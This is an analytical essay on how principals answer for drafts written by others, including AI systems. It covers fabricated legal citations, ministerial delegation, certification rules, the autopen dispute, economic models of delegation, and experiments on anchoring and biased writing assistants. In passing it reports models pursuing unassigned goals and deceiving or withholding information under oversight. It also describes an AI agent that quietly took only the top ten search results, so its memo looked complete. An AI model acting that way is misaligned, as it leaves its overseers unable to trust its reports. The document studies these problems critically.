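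A second check can also fail. In a 2025 California case that the English judges describe, K&L Gates lawyers filed a brief containing fake research that someone else had sent them. When the court questioned two of the citations, the lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. Judge Henry Wingate's corrected order had the same problem. In both cases, people repaired only the faults that others had pointed out, even though those faults were good evidence that the whole text was unreliable.

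In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, a New York court told a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited. He asked ChatGPT for them, and it made up extracts. This did not verify the citations, because he had gone back to the drafter that made the mistake.

### More than 2,000 decisions

The usual source for the scale of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By August there were more than 1,800, according to Ho and Martin's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026). The legal AI company Vaquill gives a count of 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

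Charlotin was therefore adding about five decisions a day between May and October, although some may have been older decisions he had only just found. The list mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material. It includes people who represented themselves, so it does not measure lawyers' mistakes alone. It also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Nobody can turn the count into an error rate without knowing how many filings used AI.

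Lawyers cannot avoid the problem just by choosing specialist software. Ho and Martin cite an evaluation that one of them co-authored. In it, leading AI legal research products, which search real legal databases before they answer, hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Some have probably improved since, but in August 2026 Ho and Martin were still finding serious errors in one of them.

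Courts have begun to demand verification directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can check each citation quickly, but this will not reveal a precedent that the brief leaves out.

### Decisions in a minister's name

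Although a partner can read every brief that goes out under her name, a British minister cannot read every decision her department makes and is not legally required to.

During the Second World War, the British government took over a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. An official had signed the order, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter personally. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all in person. When a responsible official makes a decision under the minister's authority, the decision is legally the minister's own. If the minister leaves an important matter to someone too junior, Parliament can hold him to account.

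A lawyer who files a brief without checking it breaks Rule 11, but under the Carltona principle a minister does nothing unlawful by being unaware of a decision that an official made in the minister's name, and the decision is valid. People can still go to court if the official misread the statute or acted unfairly, but they cannot usually win just by proving that the minister never saw the file.

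Parliament can question a minister about a scandal, but it is unlikely to hear about one badly reasoned letter refusing one person a permit. A minister may also keep her job after a serious failure if her party has a secure majority. Ministerial responsibility therefore gives the public someone to blame for large failures, and leaves small ones to complaints, appeals and the department's own checks.

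Lord Greene was talking about responsible officials. If an AI system drafts a letter and an official decides to send it, the principle applies as usual. It is much less clear that the principle would apply if the system made the decision and no official considered it.

### Boxes to tick

A matter important enough to reach the minister or president often arrives as a decision memo, a short paper that sets out the problem, lists some options, recommends one and provides boxes to tick. The executive may spend only a few minutes on it.

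Suppose engineers find that an old bridge is weakening. Officials offer the transport minister three options: close the bridge, spend £40 million on repairs, or do nothing. Closing it would cut off a town and doing nothing might kill someone, so she ticks the box for repairs. She may not know that the officials had also considered banning lorries, which would cost £1 million and make the bridge safe for another ten years. They left it out because they thought drivers would ignore the ban.

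The officials may be right about the drivers. But the minister might have preferred to try the ban with cameras and heavy fines, and the memo gave her no reason to think of it. She chose among the three options after the officials had already made the most important choice, which was what options to give her. Delegation theory treats the power to set the options as a subject of its own.

The tick is good evidence that the minister approved the repairs, but poor evidence that she would have approved them if she had known everything the officials knew. She could protect herself by asking which options they dropped and why, or by hearing from someone who disagrees with the recommendation. If officials had to list the rejected options in the memo, with a line on each, she would not have to remember to ask.

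An AI drafter can narrow the choice without anyone intending it. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to find out which objections the public had raised to a US agency's decision to withdraw its environmental review rules, and whether the agency had answered them. In 18 minutes the model downloaded more than 500,000 words from the file of 88,800 public comments and wrote a structured memo with quotations and precise citations.

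Ho and Martin found the memo strikingly useful. But when they inspected how the model had worked, they saw that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search, so it could have missed an objection that only one group had raised. A reader could check every citation in such a memo, find them all correct, and still not learn about the missing objection. The search log would show her where to look, if she knew to ask for it.

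### Certifying the accounts

Chief executives sign company accounts that hundreds of people may have helped prepare. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to make it harder for executives to say they had not known what was in the accounts. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify each annual and quarterly report.

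Executives certify that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no important false or misleading statement and presents the company's finances fairly. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that those controls are designed to bring important information to their attention, and that they have recently evaluated them. Without these further statements, executives could protect themselves by knowing less. They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud involving managers or others with a significant role in them.

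An executive who says nobody told her about a fraud has to explain why her system for finding out failed. This is a clever way to deal with ignorance, because it requires her to set up a way to learn the important numbers without expecting her to know every one.

Many companies support these certificates with a chain of internal ones, which Section 302 does not require. The finance manager of each subsidiary certifies its figures to a regional head, who certifies the region's figures to the chief financial officer. A manager who has to sign may ask questions she would otherwise have skipped, and she knows her part of the business far better than the chief executive does.

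The chain can also make the chief executive too confident. Suppose 40 subsidiaries use the same accounting software and it records some sales too early. All 40 managers may honestly certify figures that are wrong. Because their errors are correlated, the 40 signatures are much weaker evidence than 40 independent checks would be. Managers at each level may also sign because those below them have signed, as Lunsford relied on Reeves.

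It is difficult to tell whether certification has made accounts more accurate. The same Act created a regulator for auditors and introduced outside audits of many companies' internal controls, so any of these changes could explain any improvement after 2002. The certification rule also applied to listed companies generally, so there is no obvious group of similar but exempt companies to compare them with.

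### The president's autopen

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that a president could sign a bill by directing a subordinate to add his signature, for example by autopen. The president still had to make the decision to approve the bill himself.

That makes good legal sense, but it means that an autopen signature cannot prove the president ordered it, because the machine produces the same signature when an aide uses it without asking.

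This became a public dispute in 2025. President Joe Biden's staff had used an autopen to sign many of the pardons and commutations he granted near the end of his term. In March his successor, Donald Trump, declared some of the pardons void and claimed Biden had known nothing about them. In June Trump ordered an investigation into whether aides had used the autopen to hide Biden's mental decline and exercise his powers themselves.

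Biden replied that he had made the decisions. He told the *New York Times* in July that he had approved the pardons orally and that his staff had used the autopen because there were so many. For some large groups, he had approved the criteria rather than each name.

In October the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported that the records did not adequately show Biden's personal approval, and argued that actions without such proof should be void. The committee's Democrats replied that the witnesses gave no evidence that aides had acted without his authority. Much of the written record consisted of emails in which aides reported or confirmed what Biden had decided. Those emails support his account, but they come from the people his critics accuse.

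The weak record does not show that the aides acted alone, because a president who decides things in meetings will leave few papers of his own whether or not he is in full control. The critics would need evidence that Biden had not approved a particular document, and general evidence about his health cannot show that.

The large groups raise a harder question because the 2005 opinion was about a president who had decided to sign a particular bill. It did not address a president who sets criteria and leaves his staff to work out who meets them. Under Carltona, it is ordinary for an official to apply a minister's policy to individual cases, but the comparison is limited because the US Constitution gives the power to pardon to the president personally.

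Signing by hand would not have settled this either, because a president can sign a list of 2,000 names without reading it, just as a judge can sign a clerk's draft unread. A short note he wrote himself in advance, by hand, stating the criteria he had chosen would be better evidence of his decision than signatures.

### Bad text or bad supervision?

None of these regimes simply punishes a principal because a text turned out to be wrong.

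| Regime | Who answers | What gets them into trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | The signer, and usually the firm | Filing a text without a reasonable check |
| Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | Partners and supervisors | Failing to make reasonable efforts to supervise, or knowingly letting misconduct stand |
| English courts' control of lawyers | The lawyers in the case, and perhaps their leaders | Putting false material before a court, or responding badly to a warning |
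| Carltona principle | The minister, to Parliament | Whatever Parliament decides not to tolerate |
| Section 302 | The chief executive and chief financial officer | Certifying what they know to be false, or certifying controls they have not evaluated |
| Autopen opinion | Nobody directly, but the document may be invalid | A signature that the president did not authorise |

Rule 11 comes closest to punishing bad text, because a fake citation alone usually shows that nobody made a reasonable check. It does much less about omissions, because a careful reader could have missed them too.

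Rules about supervision can reach further, because a regulator can ask how a firm or department finds omissions before one causes harm. But writing a policy is easier than proving that anyone follows it. Butler Snow's precautions were good enough to spare the firm sanctions, but they did not stop one of its partners from pasting in five false citations.

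## What does the theory of delegation predict about a principal who mostly reads drafts?

William Lunsford relied on Matthew Reeves's citations for more than ten years, apparently without opening the cases. A sensible principal might do much the same, because checking takes time and the drafter is usually right, although the habit looks careless after the Alabama ruling. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of when this kind of trust is worthwhile and how far a drafter can exploit it.

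### When the principal usually doesn't know

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical at first. At least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick at random. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects would yield, and learns either everything or nothing. If the boss learns, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither learns anything, they don't take on a project.

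For a principal who signs drafts, the projects are the different texts she could issue. Let E be the probability that she finds out which text is best for her, and e the probability that the drafter finds out which is best for him. Congruence, a, is how often these are the same text. If her best text is worth 1 to her, and a text that only the drafter prefers is worth 0, then before counting the cost of anyone's effort she can expect

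value = E + (1 − E) × e × a

The drafter has real authority when he knows and she doesn't, which happens in (1 − E) × e of cases.

| Principal | E | e | a | Value to her | Drafter decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out fairly often | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Rarely finds out | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 86% |
| Rarely finds out, and the drafter agrees with her less | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 86% |

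A principal who goes from the first row to the second gives up most of her checking and loses only 0.07, so she will probably be satisfied with the change. The danger is that when congruence falls, as in the third row, she loses another 0.26 while her daily routine stays the same and she approves the same share of drafts as before.

The right to overrule a drafter is also worth little to a principal who rarely uses it. If she gave it up and she and the drafter worked as hard as before, she would lose E × e × (1 − a), because her authority matters only when both of them know the facts and they disagree. The loss is 0.054 in the first row and 0.009 in the second, so a judge who almost never looks behind the draft would lose less than 1 percent of a perfect result.

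If the principal checks more, the drafter may respond by working less. A clerk whose judge redoes every case from scratch, for example, may well stop reading the whole record. The drafter does the research partly because he may get his way, and his chance of that is 1 − E. If the principal raises E from 0.05 to 0.30, his reward for finding a good text falls by about a quarter. If his chance of finding one then drops from 0.9 to below about 0.78, she ends up worse off than when she hardly checked, even before counting her extra hours.

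Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm always gives its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because subordinates can believe that an overloaded manager won't interfere. This doesn't justify Judge Beverly Martin's two decisions a day, which came from the number of appeals and not from a plan to motivate her clerks.

The argument also applies only to matters of judgement. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. A fake citation is wrong in this sense, but choosing one legal ground for a ruling over another usually isn't. A partner can therefore check every citation without discouraging her associates, though she might discourage them if she rewrote every argument.

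The model explains why conscientious people rubber-stamp when they are busy or hurried. In a version where the boss investigates only after the proposal arrives, she investigates less when the decision is more urgent. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. They also suggest that a subordinate may have reason to deliver a proposal late if the boss would dislike it, although a boss who understands this could treat lateness as a warning.

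The Supreme Court is harder to explain with Aghion and Tirole's model. In the model, a principal tries harder to learn the facts when more is at stake, so clerks should matter least in the biggest cases. But Bonica and colleagues found that clerks' politics mattered most in those cases. A principal in the model who knows the facts follows her own preferences, and nobody can persuade her to change them. If clerks influence justices mostly by persuading them, the model leaves out the main way clerks affect decisions.

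### When rejecting a draft is expensive

A principal who dislikes a draft still has to compare it with what happens if she rejects it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed how this comparison affects local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending is set at a fallback level fixed by law. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

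If the fallback is no school budget at all, most voters will accept far more spending than they would like. The worse the fallback, the more spending the official can get approved. Voters may therefore be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because that removes the threat of closed schools.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where the fallback for each school district grew by 6 percent a year from a base related to its spending in 1916. Nobody in the 1970s could change that base. If the model is right, districts with a low base should have spent more than otherwise similar districts with a high one. If officials have no special power, the base should make no difference.

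Romer and Rosenthal's voters cannot ask for another proposal, but a principal usually can, at a cost. The model fits drafting much better with this redrafting cost added. For example, a member of Congress wants a tax credit for every kind of flood defence, which is 0 on a line. Current law, at 4, gives no credit. The makers of flood walls have drafted a bill for her, and they would like it to cover only "permanent engineered barriers", at 3. Her loss is the outcome's distance from 0.

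If she rejects their draft, she can keep current law and lose 4, or pay the redrafting cost and get exactly the text she wants. She will therefore accept any draft that costs her no more than the cheaper of these, and the makers will push as far towards 3 as she will tolerate:

position of the draft = the smallest of (drafter's preferred position, status quo, redrafting cost)

If redrafting costs 1, the makers set the draft at 1. If it costs 5, she would rather accept anything up to 4 than redraft, so the makers get the 3 they want. She doesn't send the draft back in either case. Being able to redraft easily protects her even if she never does it, so the number of drafts a principal rejects is a poor measure of her control. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point about counting how often a boss overrules her staff, because staff don't ask for what they expect her to refuse.

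Some evidence for this logic comes from ordinary employment. Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006) argue that firms give more authority to workers who are costly to replace, even when those workers know no more than the boss. In a national survey of organisations, they found that workers had more autonomy where it cost more to part with them, as they expected.

An AI drafter may keep much of its power even though it can produce a new version in seconds, because the principal still has to know what to ask for and then read the result. If checking a 20-page bill takes her a day, each new version takes her another day. Asking the same system again may also produce the same slant in different words.

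More proposals can even leave a committee or a legislature worse off. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another, adapting each to whatever has just passed. Under a condition that holds in many realistic settings, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters look ahead. She does this by assembling a different majority each time, so the result should worry a chamber that votes on a long series of amendments from one source, but not a principal who decides alone.

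Many state legislators introduced model bills with only minor changes in wording because those without staff had no easy way to get another text.

However, the model cannot explain the sponsors who had not realised that an interest group wrote their bill. It assumes that everyone understands the draft perfectly and that the principal knows what she is conceding. A legislator who does not notice that "permanent engineered barriers" shuts out a cheaper product has not knowingly conceded that point. Rosenthal (2012) accepted in *The Setter Model* that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". To predict an outcome, the modeller has to specify what everybody wants, what they know, how far ahead they look and what the rules allow.

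### When to ask for advice and when to hand over the decision

The principal could also ask the drafter only for advice and write the text herself, rather than accept or refuse his draft. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who advises a decision-maker when she wants something slightly different from what he wants and cannot check what he says. In the model, he reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and she can learn more the closer their preferences are.

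Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on an old bridge. Only her official knows the right amount, which is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £100 million. He would always like to spend £5 million more than she would. Both dislike large errors much more than small ones, so each measures loss by the square of the error. On a scale where £100 million is 1, his bias, b, is 0.05.

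He cannot credibly tell her the exact figure. If she believed him, he would add £5 million. Knowing this, she would subtract £5 million, and he would then add more. He can credibly choose only between a few vague statements, each covering a range of figures. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that each range in this case must be longer than the one below it by 4b, here £20 million. Statements about high figures have to be vaguer because he is tempted to exaggerate upwards.

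With these numbers he can use at most three ranges. He can tell her that the right amount is below £13 million, between £13 million and £47 million, or above £47 million. She spends the midpoint of whichever range he names. If the bridge needs £95 million, she spends £73 million.

If she asks for his advice, her average loss is about 0.016, which corresponds to a typical error of £12.6 million. If she let him decide, he would always spend £5 million too much, and her loss would be 0.05², or 0.0025.

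Wouter Dessein compared these two arrangements more generally in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) and found that the principal does better to hand over the decision, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. The table applies this result to the bridge, using "typical error" to mean the square root of the average squared error.

| Official's bias | Ranges he can use | Typical error if he advises | Typical error if he decides |
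|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 7 | £5.7 million | £1 million |
| £5 million | 3 | £12.6 million | £5 million |
| £20 million | 2 | £24.7 million | £20 million |
| £30 million | 1 (no information) | £28.9 million | £30 million |

The minister should keep the decision only in the last row, where she learns nothing from him and might as well guess £50 million. This is surprising if you think of the final say as a safeguard.

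Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. A signature works as a veto if the principal can accept or refuse a draft but not write it. A drafter who fears refusal will write what he thinks she will sign, even if he thinks something else is right. But *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model with the opposite result. In that model, a veto is better whenever the conflict still leaves room for useful advice, provided that bad proposals are common enough and the veto makes the agent drop them. I expect most offices that issue thousands of texts to look more like the second model, since some of those texts will be plainly bad.

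In one setting that Deimen and Szalay study, it makes no difference whether the principal takes advice or delegates, because the informed party gets its way whoever has formal authority. The law also limits the choice. Under the Carltona principle, a minister can leave a decision to an official, but a lawyer cannot delegate her Rule 11 duty to an associate, however good the associate is.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an expert whose interests differ from the decision-maker's passes on only coarse information. The decision memo is consistent with this, since an official who knows a great deal about a bridge gives the minister three boxes to tick. But officials may also keep memos short because ministers are busy, so the fit is suggestive at best.

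The model does not explain why Justice Antonin Scalia often deliberately hired a liberal clerk. If advice is more informative when preferences are closer, he should have hired only conservatives. His choice makes more sense in models with several advisers. Wolitzky describes one in which two experts both know the truth, and the principal responds to any disagreement with a decision that both would hate, so neither gains by lying if the other is honest. Wolitzky concedes that this threat may not be realistic, but a principal can still compare advisers who lean in opposite directions fairly easily.

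Even a single biased adviser can be honest about some things. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the customer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain. A minister could likewise trust an official's ranking of two bridge designs without trusting him on whether the bridge needs replacing.

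### Inspections and complaints

A principal who can't check every text can inspect some of them routinely or wait for somebody to complain. In a 1984 paper on how the US Congress oversees government agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called the first method "police patrols" and the second "fire alarms".

Inspections take the principal's time even when nothing is wrong. When she relies on complaints, other people do most of the checking, and they often know more than she does, as CorMedix's lawyer did about the cases that Judge Julien Neals cited.

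But a complaint requires someone who sees the text, recognises the fault and can act on it. The Louisiana prisoners had no lawyers to do that. Nobody complains about an option that officials left out of a memo either, because nobody outside the office knows about it. Of the two, only inspection can find such faults, and only if the inspector looks at more than the finished text.

Inspection can also prevent faults. If a drafter saves one hour by not looking up his citations, and getting caught would be as bad for him as losing 40 hours, he has reason to look them up as long as the chance of getting caught is above 1 in 40. The principal can therefore deter this shortcut while reading only a small share of the work.

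Neither method explains why Judge Henry Wingate's corrected order still cited a nonexistent case. A principal who receives a complaint learns where one fault is, but she still has to decide whether to search for others.

### Which assumptions are doubtful for AI?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that this theory applies to AI systems that work on behalf of a person or another AI system. The system has information its principal lacks. It may have read documents she has not seen, she cannot interpret its internal parameters, and its explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced its answer. They also cite experiments in which models pursued goals nobody had given them. How far the theory extends to systems much more capable than their principals is a separate debate, but several of its assumptions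 are already doubtful for ordinary drafting.

One assumption of the theory is that the drafter responds to incentives. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the usual remedy with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard her worker digs. If she offers him $100 for finding gold instead of a fixed wage, her expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433. A legislator can't make a chatbot an equivalent offer. The company that trained it shaped its behaviour with rewards before she used it, and being caught in a mistake has no consequence that it is known to care about. She can still find faults by inspecting its work, but she can't count on inspection to deter them.

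This also removes one argument against checking, which is that a clerk may do less research if he expects the judge to overrule him. There is no obvious reason why an AI drafter would do the same. If its success rate stays at 0.9, a principal who raises E from 0.05 to 0.30 keeps the whole gain of 0.07. That conclusion is tentative, because Rauba and colleagues also cite evidence that some models deceive people or withhold information under oversight.

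The models also assume that the principal knows the drafter's bias. The minister can interpret her official's three ranges only because she knows that he wants to spend £5 million more than she does. A legislator can guess what a flood-wall company wants, but an AI drafter's slant may vary with the subject or wording of the request, and may change when the developer updates the system.

A principal who underestimates that slant will check too little. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the benefit to her of finding out for herself is 1 − e × a, where e is the chance that the drafter is informed and a is the congruence between their interests. If e is 0.9 and she thinks congruence is 0.8, she puts the benefit at 0.28. If congruence is really 0.5, the benefit is 0.55, so she is underestimating the value of checking by about half. She will also tend to discover her mistake late, because she learns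 how often the drafter agrees with her mainly by checking.

Finally, each of the three models concerns one decision at a time. A bill contains hundreds of choices, and a single number for congruence can't show that a drafter shares the legislator's wishes on nearly all of them but not on a definition that matters. An AI system may also draft for thousands of principals at once. When a clerk misreads a statute, one judge may sign a bad opinion, but if a widely used system misreads it, judges, lawyers and legislators could all sign the same mistake in the same week. Each might reasonably have decided that her own draft was not worth checking.

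## What do people miss when they review a finished draft?

People often assume that checking a text is easier than writing one, and for many faults they are right. A partner can look up a case in far less time than her associate needed to find it, even if she is no better at research.

The assumption fails for claims that something does not exist. If the associate reports that no case goes against the client's argument, the partner can confirm it only by repeating the search, which is most of the work she delegated. A bad enough draft can take longer to fix than a new one would take to write, as a House adviser said of AI-drafted bills.

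### Faults that show and faults that don't

The faults in a draft differ in what a reader needs in order to find them.

| Fault | Example | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, muddle or bad style | A bill that defines "State" in two different ways | The draft and some attention |
| False statement about a source | An invented case, or a real one with the outcome reversed | The source |
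| Omission | An objection missing from a memo because the search was too narrow | Some other way of knowing what should be there |

Even obvious faults get through if nobody looks for them. An amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office had the words "Claude responded:" at the top. But good AI systems write clearly, so a reader who judges a draft by its prose will usually be reassured. In a blinded study that Ho and Martin describe, contract law professors preferred AI answers to common hypothetical cases over fellow professors' answers in roughly 75 percent of comparisons. They rated 3.5 percent of the AI answers harmful, compared with nearly 40 percent of one professor's answers. These professors could judge the substance, but a reader who doesn't know the subject has little except the prose to go on.

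A document can contain both false statements and omissions. In research that Ho and Martin report, Westlaw's AI survey tool was asked to find every federal crime in the US Code. It invented 121 provisions and found fewer than half as many crimes as Google's Gemini Deep Research did. A reviewer who looked up each entry would have discovered the inventions but not the missing crimes, which came to light only because another system had produced a longer list.

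Readers notice an omission if they already have a list of what should be there. When Ho and Martin used the same tool to compare the open meetings laws of ten states, it gave no answer for Tennessee, which has such a law. Anyone who had asked about ten states would notice that one was missing. Readers seldom have a list of the arguments in a case or the options in a decision memo.

### The docket memo

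The memo Claude Fable 5 wrote for Ho and Martin in August 2026, about a docket (public file) of 88,800 comments, is the clearest example of an omission that a reader could not see. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, had withdrawn its rules on how federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects. An agency may have to answer each distinct issue that commenters raise, so a judge reviewing the decision would need to know what the issues were.

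The AI agent had to find out whether commenters had objected that the council lacked legal authority to act or that people had relied on the old rules, and whether the council had answered those objections adequately. It chose its own searches and finished the memo in 18 minutes.

The memo looked finished, and Ho and Martin had to go through the agent's working record to find that it had taken only the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money. In their example, an agent searches for "law professors" but not for "Sierra Club", and so misses an issue that only the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had raised.

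If the agent had run 100 searches, it would have retrieved at most 1,000 comments, or 1.1 percent of the docket. That could be enough, because people often send agencies thousands of copies of the same letter, but the searches could also have missed the one objection that would decide the case. A judge who has only the memo can't tell whether they did. Checking the citations would probably make her more confident in the memo, because they would be correct.

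This was one run on one docket, and Ho and Martin did not name an objection that the memo had missed. The test therefore shows that a serious gap could go unnoticed, but not how often this happens.

### Justice Breyer's appendix

Human drafters leave things out too. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made it hard to remove the members of an accounting regulator. To show how many other offices the ruling might affect, Justice Stephen Breyer attached to his dissent a 43-page appendix of federal officials with similar protection. His chambers presumably spent days searching the US Code, which has more than 60,000 pages.

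Ho and Martin describe how STARA, a system built at Stanford, repeated the search in under an hour. It recovered 93 percent of the agency heads on Breyer's list and found at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whom a 2008 statute protected. About a decade later the Supreme Court struck down that protection. A reader could have checked every entry in the appendix without discovering that this important example was missing.

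STARA missed 7 percent of Breyer's entries, so neither list was complete. But two incomplete lists give some idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake:

estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Suppose Breyer's list had 100 entries, and STARA found 93 of them plus eight others. The estimated total is 100 × 101 ÷ 93, or about 109. The two lists together contain 108, so about one is probably missing from both. This works only if the searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same obscure statutes, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

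Having an AI system look for gaps may not provide that independence. Ho and Martin used a model to write questions for appeals judges to ask lawyers. The model followed the lawyers' emphasis, so an issue that took up half of the briefs took up about half of the questions. Judges, however, often use the hearing to probe what the lawyers covered thinly or avoided.

### Starting from someone else's words

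A reader may see a weak argument in a draft and still accept it because it was there first. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a starting point on a later judgement. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled dice to set the prosecutor's suggested sentence in months. The dice were loaded to total 3 or 9. The sentences chosen averaged about eight months among those who rolled 9 and about five among those who rolled 3, although both groups had seen the number come from dice.

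A draft supplies arguments as well as numbers. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of these writers got an assistant set to argue that social media is good for society, and half got one set to argue that it is bad, but the researchers didn't tell them this. Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

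People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 for bad to 1 for good, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation. The writers' own views also shifted, but less. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

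Laziness does not explain this, because people with an assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. Few noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10 percent of those who already agreed with it said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. A principal who protects herself by choosing a drafter who shares her views will therefore be worst at noticing the slant she likes.

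Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how the influence works. They reanalysed 1,291 of the same writing sessions and interviewed 19 new writers while replaying what each had just written. The writers said they had been working out what they thought, but once a suggestion appeared, they began deciding whether they agreed with it. Most accepted a suggestion if it seemed broadly right, even if they would never have raised the point.

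If the assistant suggested a topic at least once, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. That figure probably exaggerates the assistant's influence, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. Someone who had begun to write about addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

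Writers who edited the assistant's suggestions mostly kept the ideas. One writer doubted that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, and so deleted "overall" from a suggested sentence about social media being good for society. The edit made the claim more modest, but the essay was still about the assistant's claim. Another described the edited text as "the same ideas, but just written differently". One person came to trust the assistant within a few minutes and, after the fourth sentence, stopped reading its suggestions to the end.

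Like judges reviewing their clerks' drafts, these writers felt in control because they could reject or change anything. Richard Posner had argued that an editor cannot perceive a first draft's influence, and their results offer his argument some support from people with no stake in how judges work. The experiments also cast doubt on how much time such help saves. Writers with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it on average but finished only 7.5 percent sooner, partly because they spent time assessing its suggestions.

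A larger experiment, published in March 2026, extended the finding to more divisive questions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes more than 2,500 people writing about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. On a five-point scale, those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those without one. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the assistant had a stronger effect than reading the same arguments as a list, so new information cannot fully explain the shift.

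The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Naaman himself writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, another 2026 study, points to a different kind of cue, but a writer who relies less on AI in general may still miss a particular slant.

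In both co-writing experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions, and people saw them while they were still writing. A judge has usually read the briefs and voted before she opens a clerk's draft, so she may be harder to sway. But a finished draft sets every topic and the order of the argument before she writes anything. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters more.

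### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants looked at 12 faces in each of 300 trials and decided whether the faces were on the whole more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had trained the system on earlier participants' slightly biased answers, and it had amplified the bias. Participants changed their answer in 32.7 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3 percent of those where it agreed.

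Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they kept it about two-thirds of the time. This is somewhat encouraging for principals who make up their minds before reading a draft. It is more worrying that participants reconsidered only 0.3 percent of the time once the AI had agreed with them, though both could have been wrong.

An AI drafter may also agree because it has adopted the principal's mistake. Ho and Martin had a model play a lawyer answering questions from appeals judges, and one question misstated what an earlier case had decided. The model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. A judge who made that mistake in her instructions could see it repeated in a fluent draft and take that as confirmation.

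Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks findings on automation bias undermine much of current policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also thought these policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe and shifting the blame for mistakes to the officials who were supposed to catch them. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

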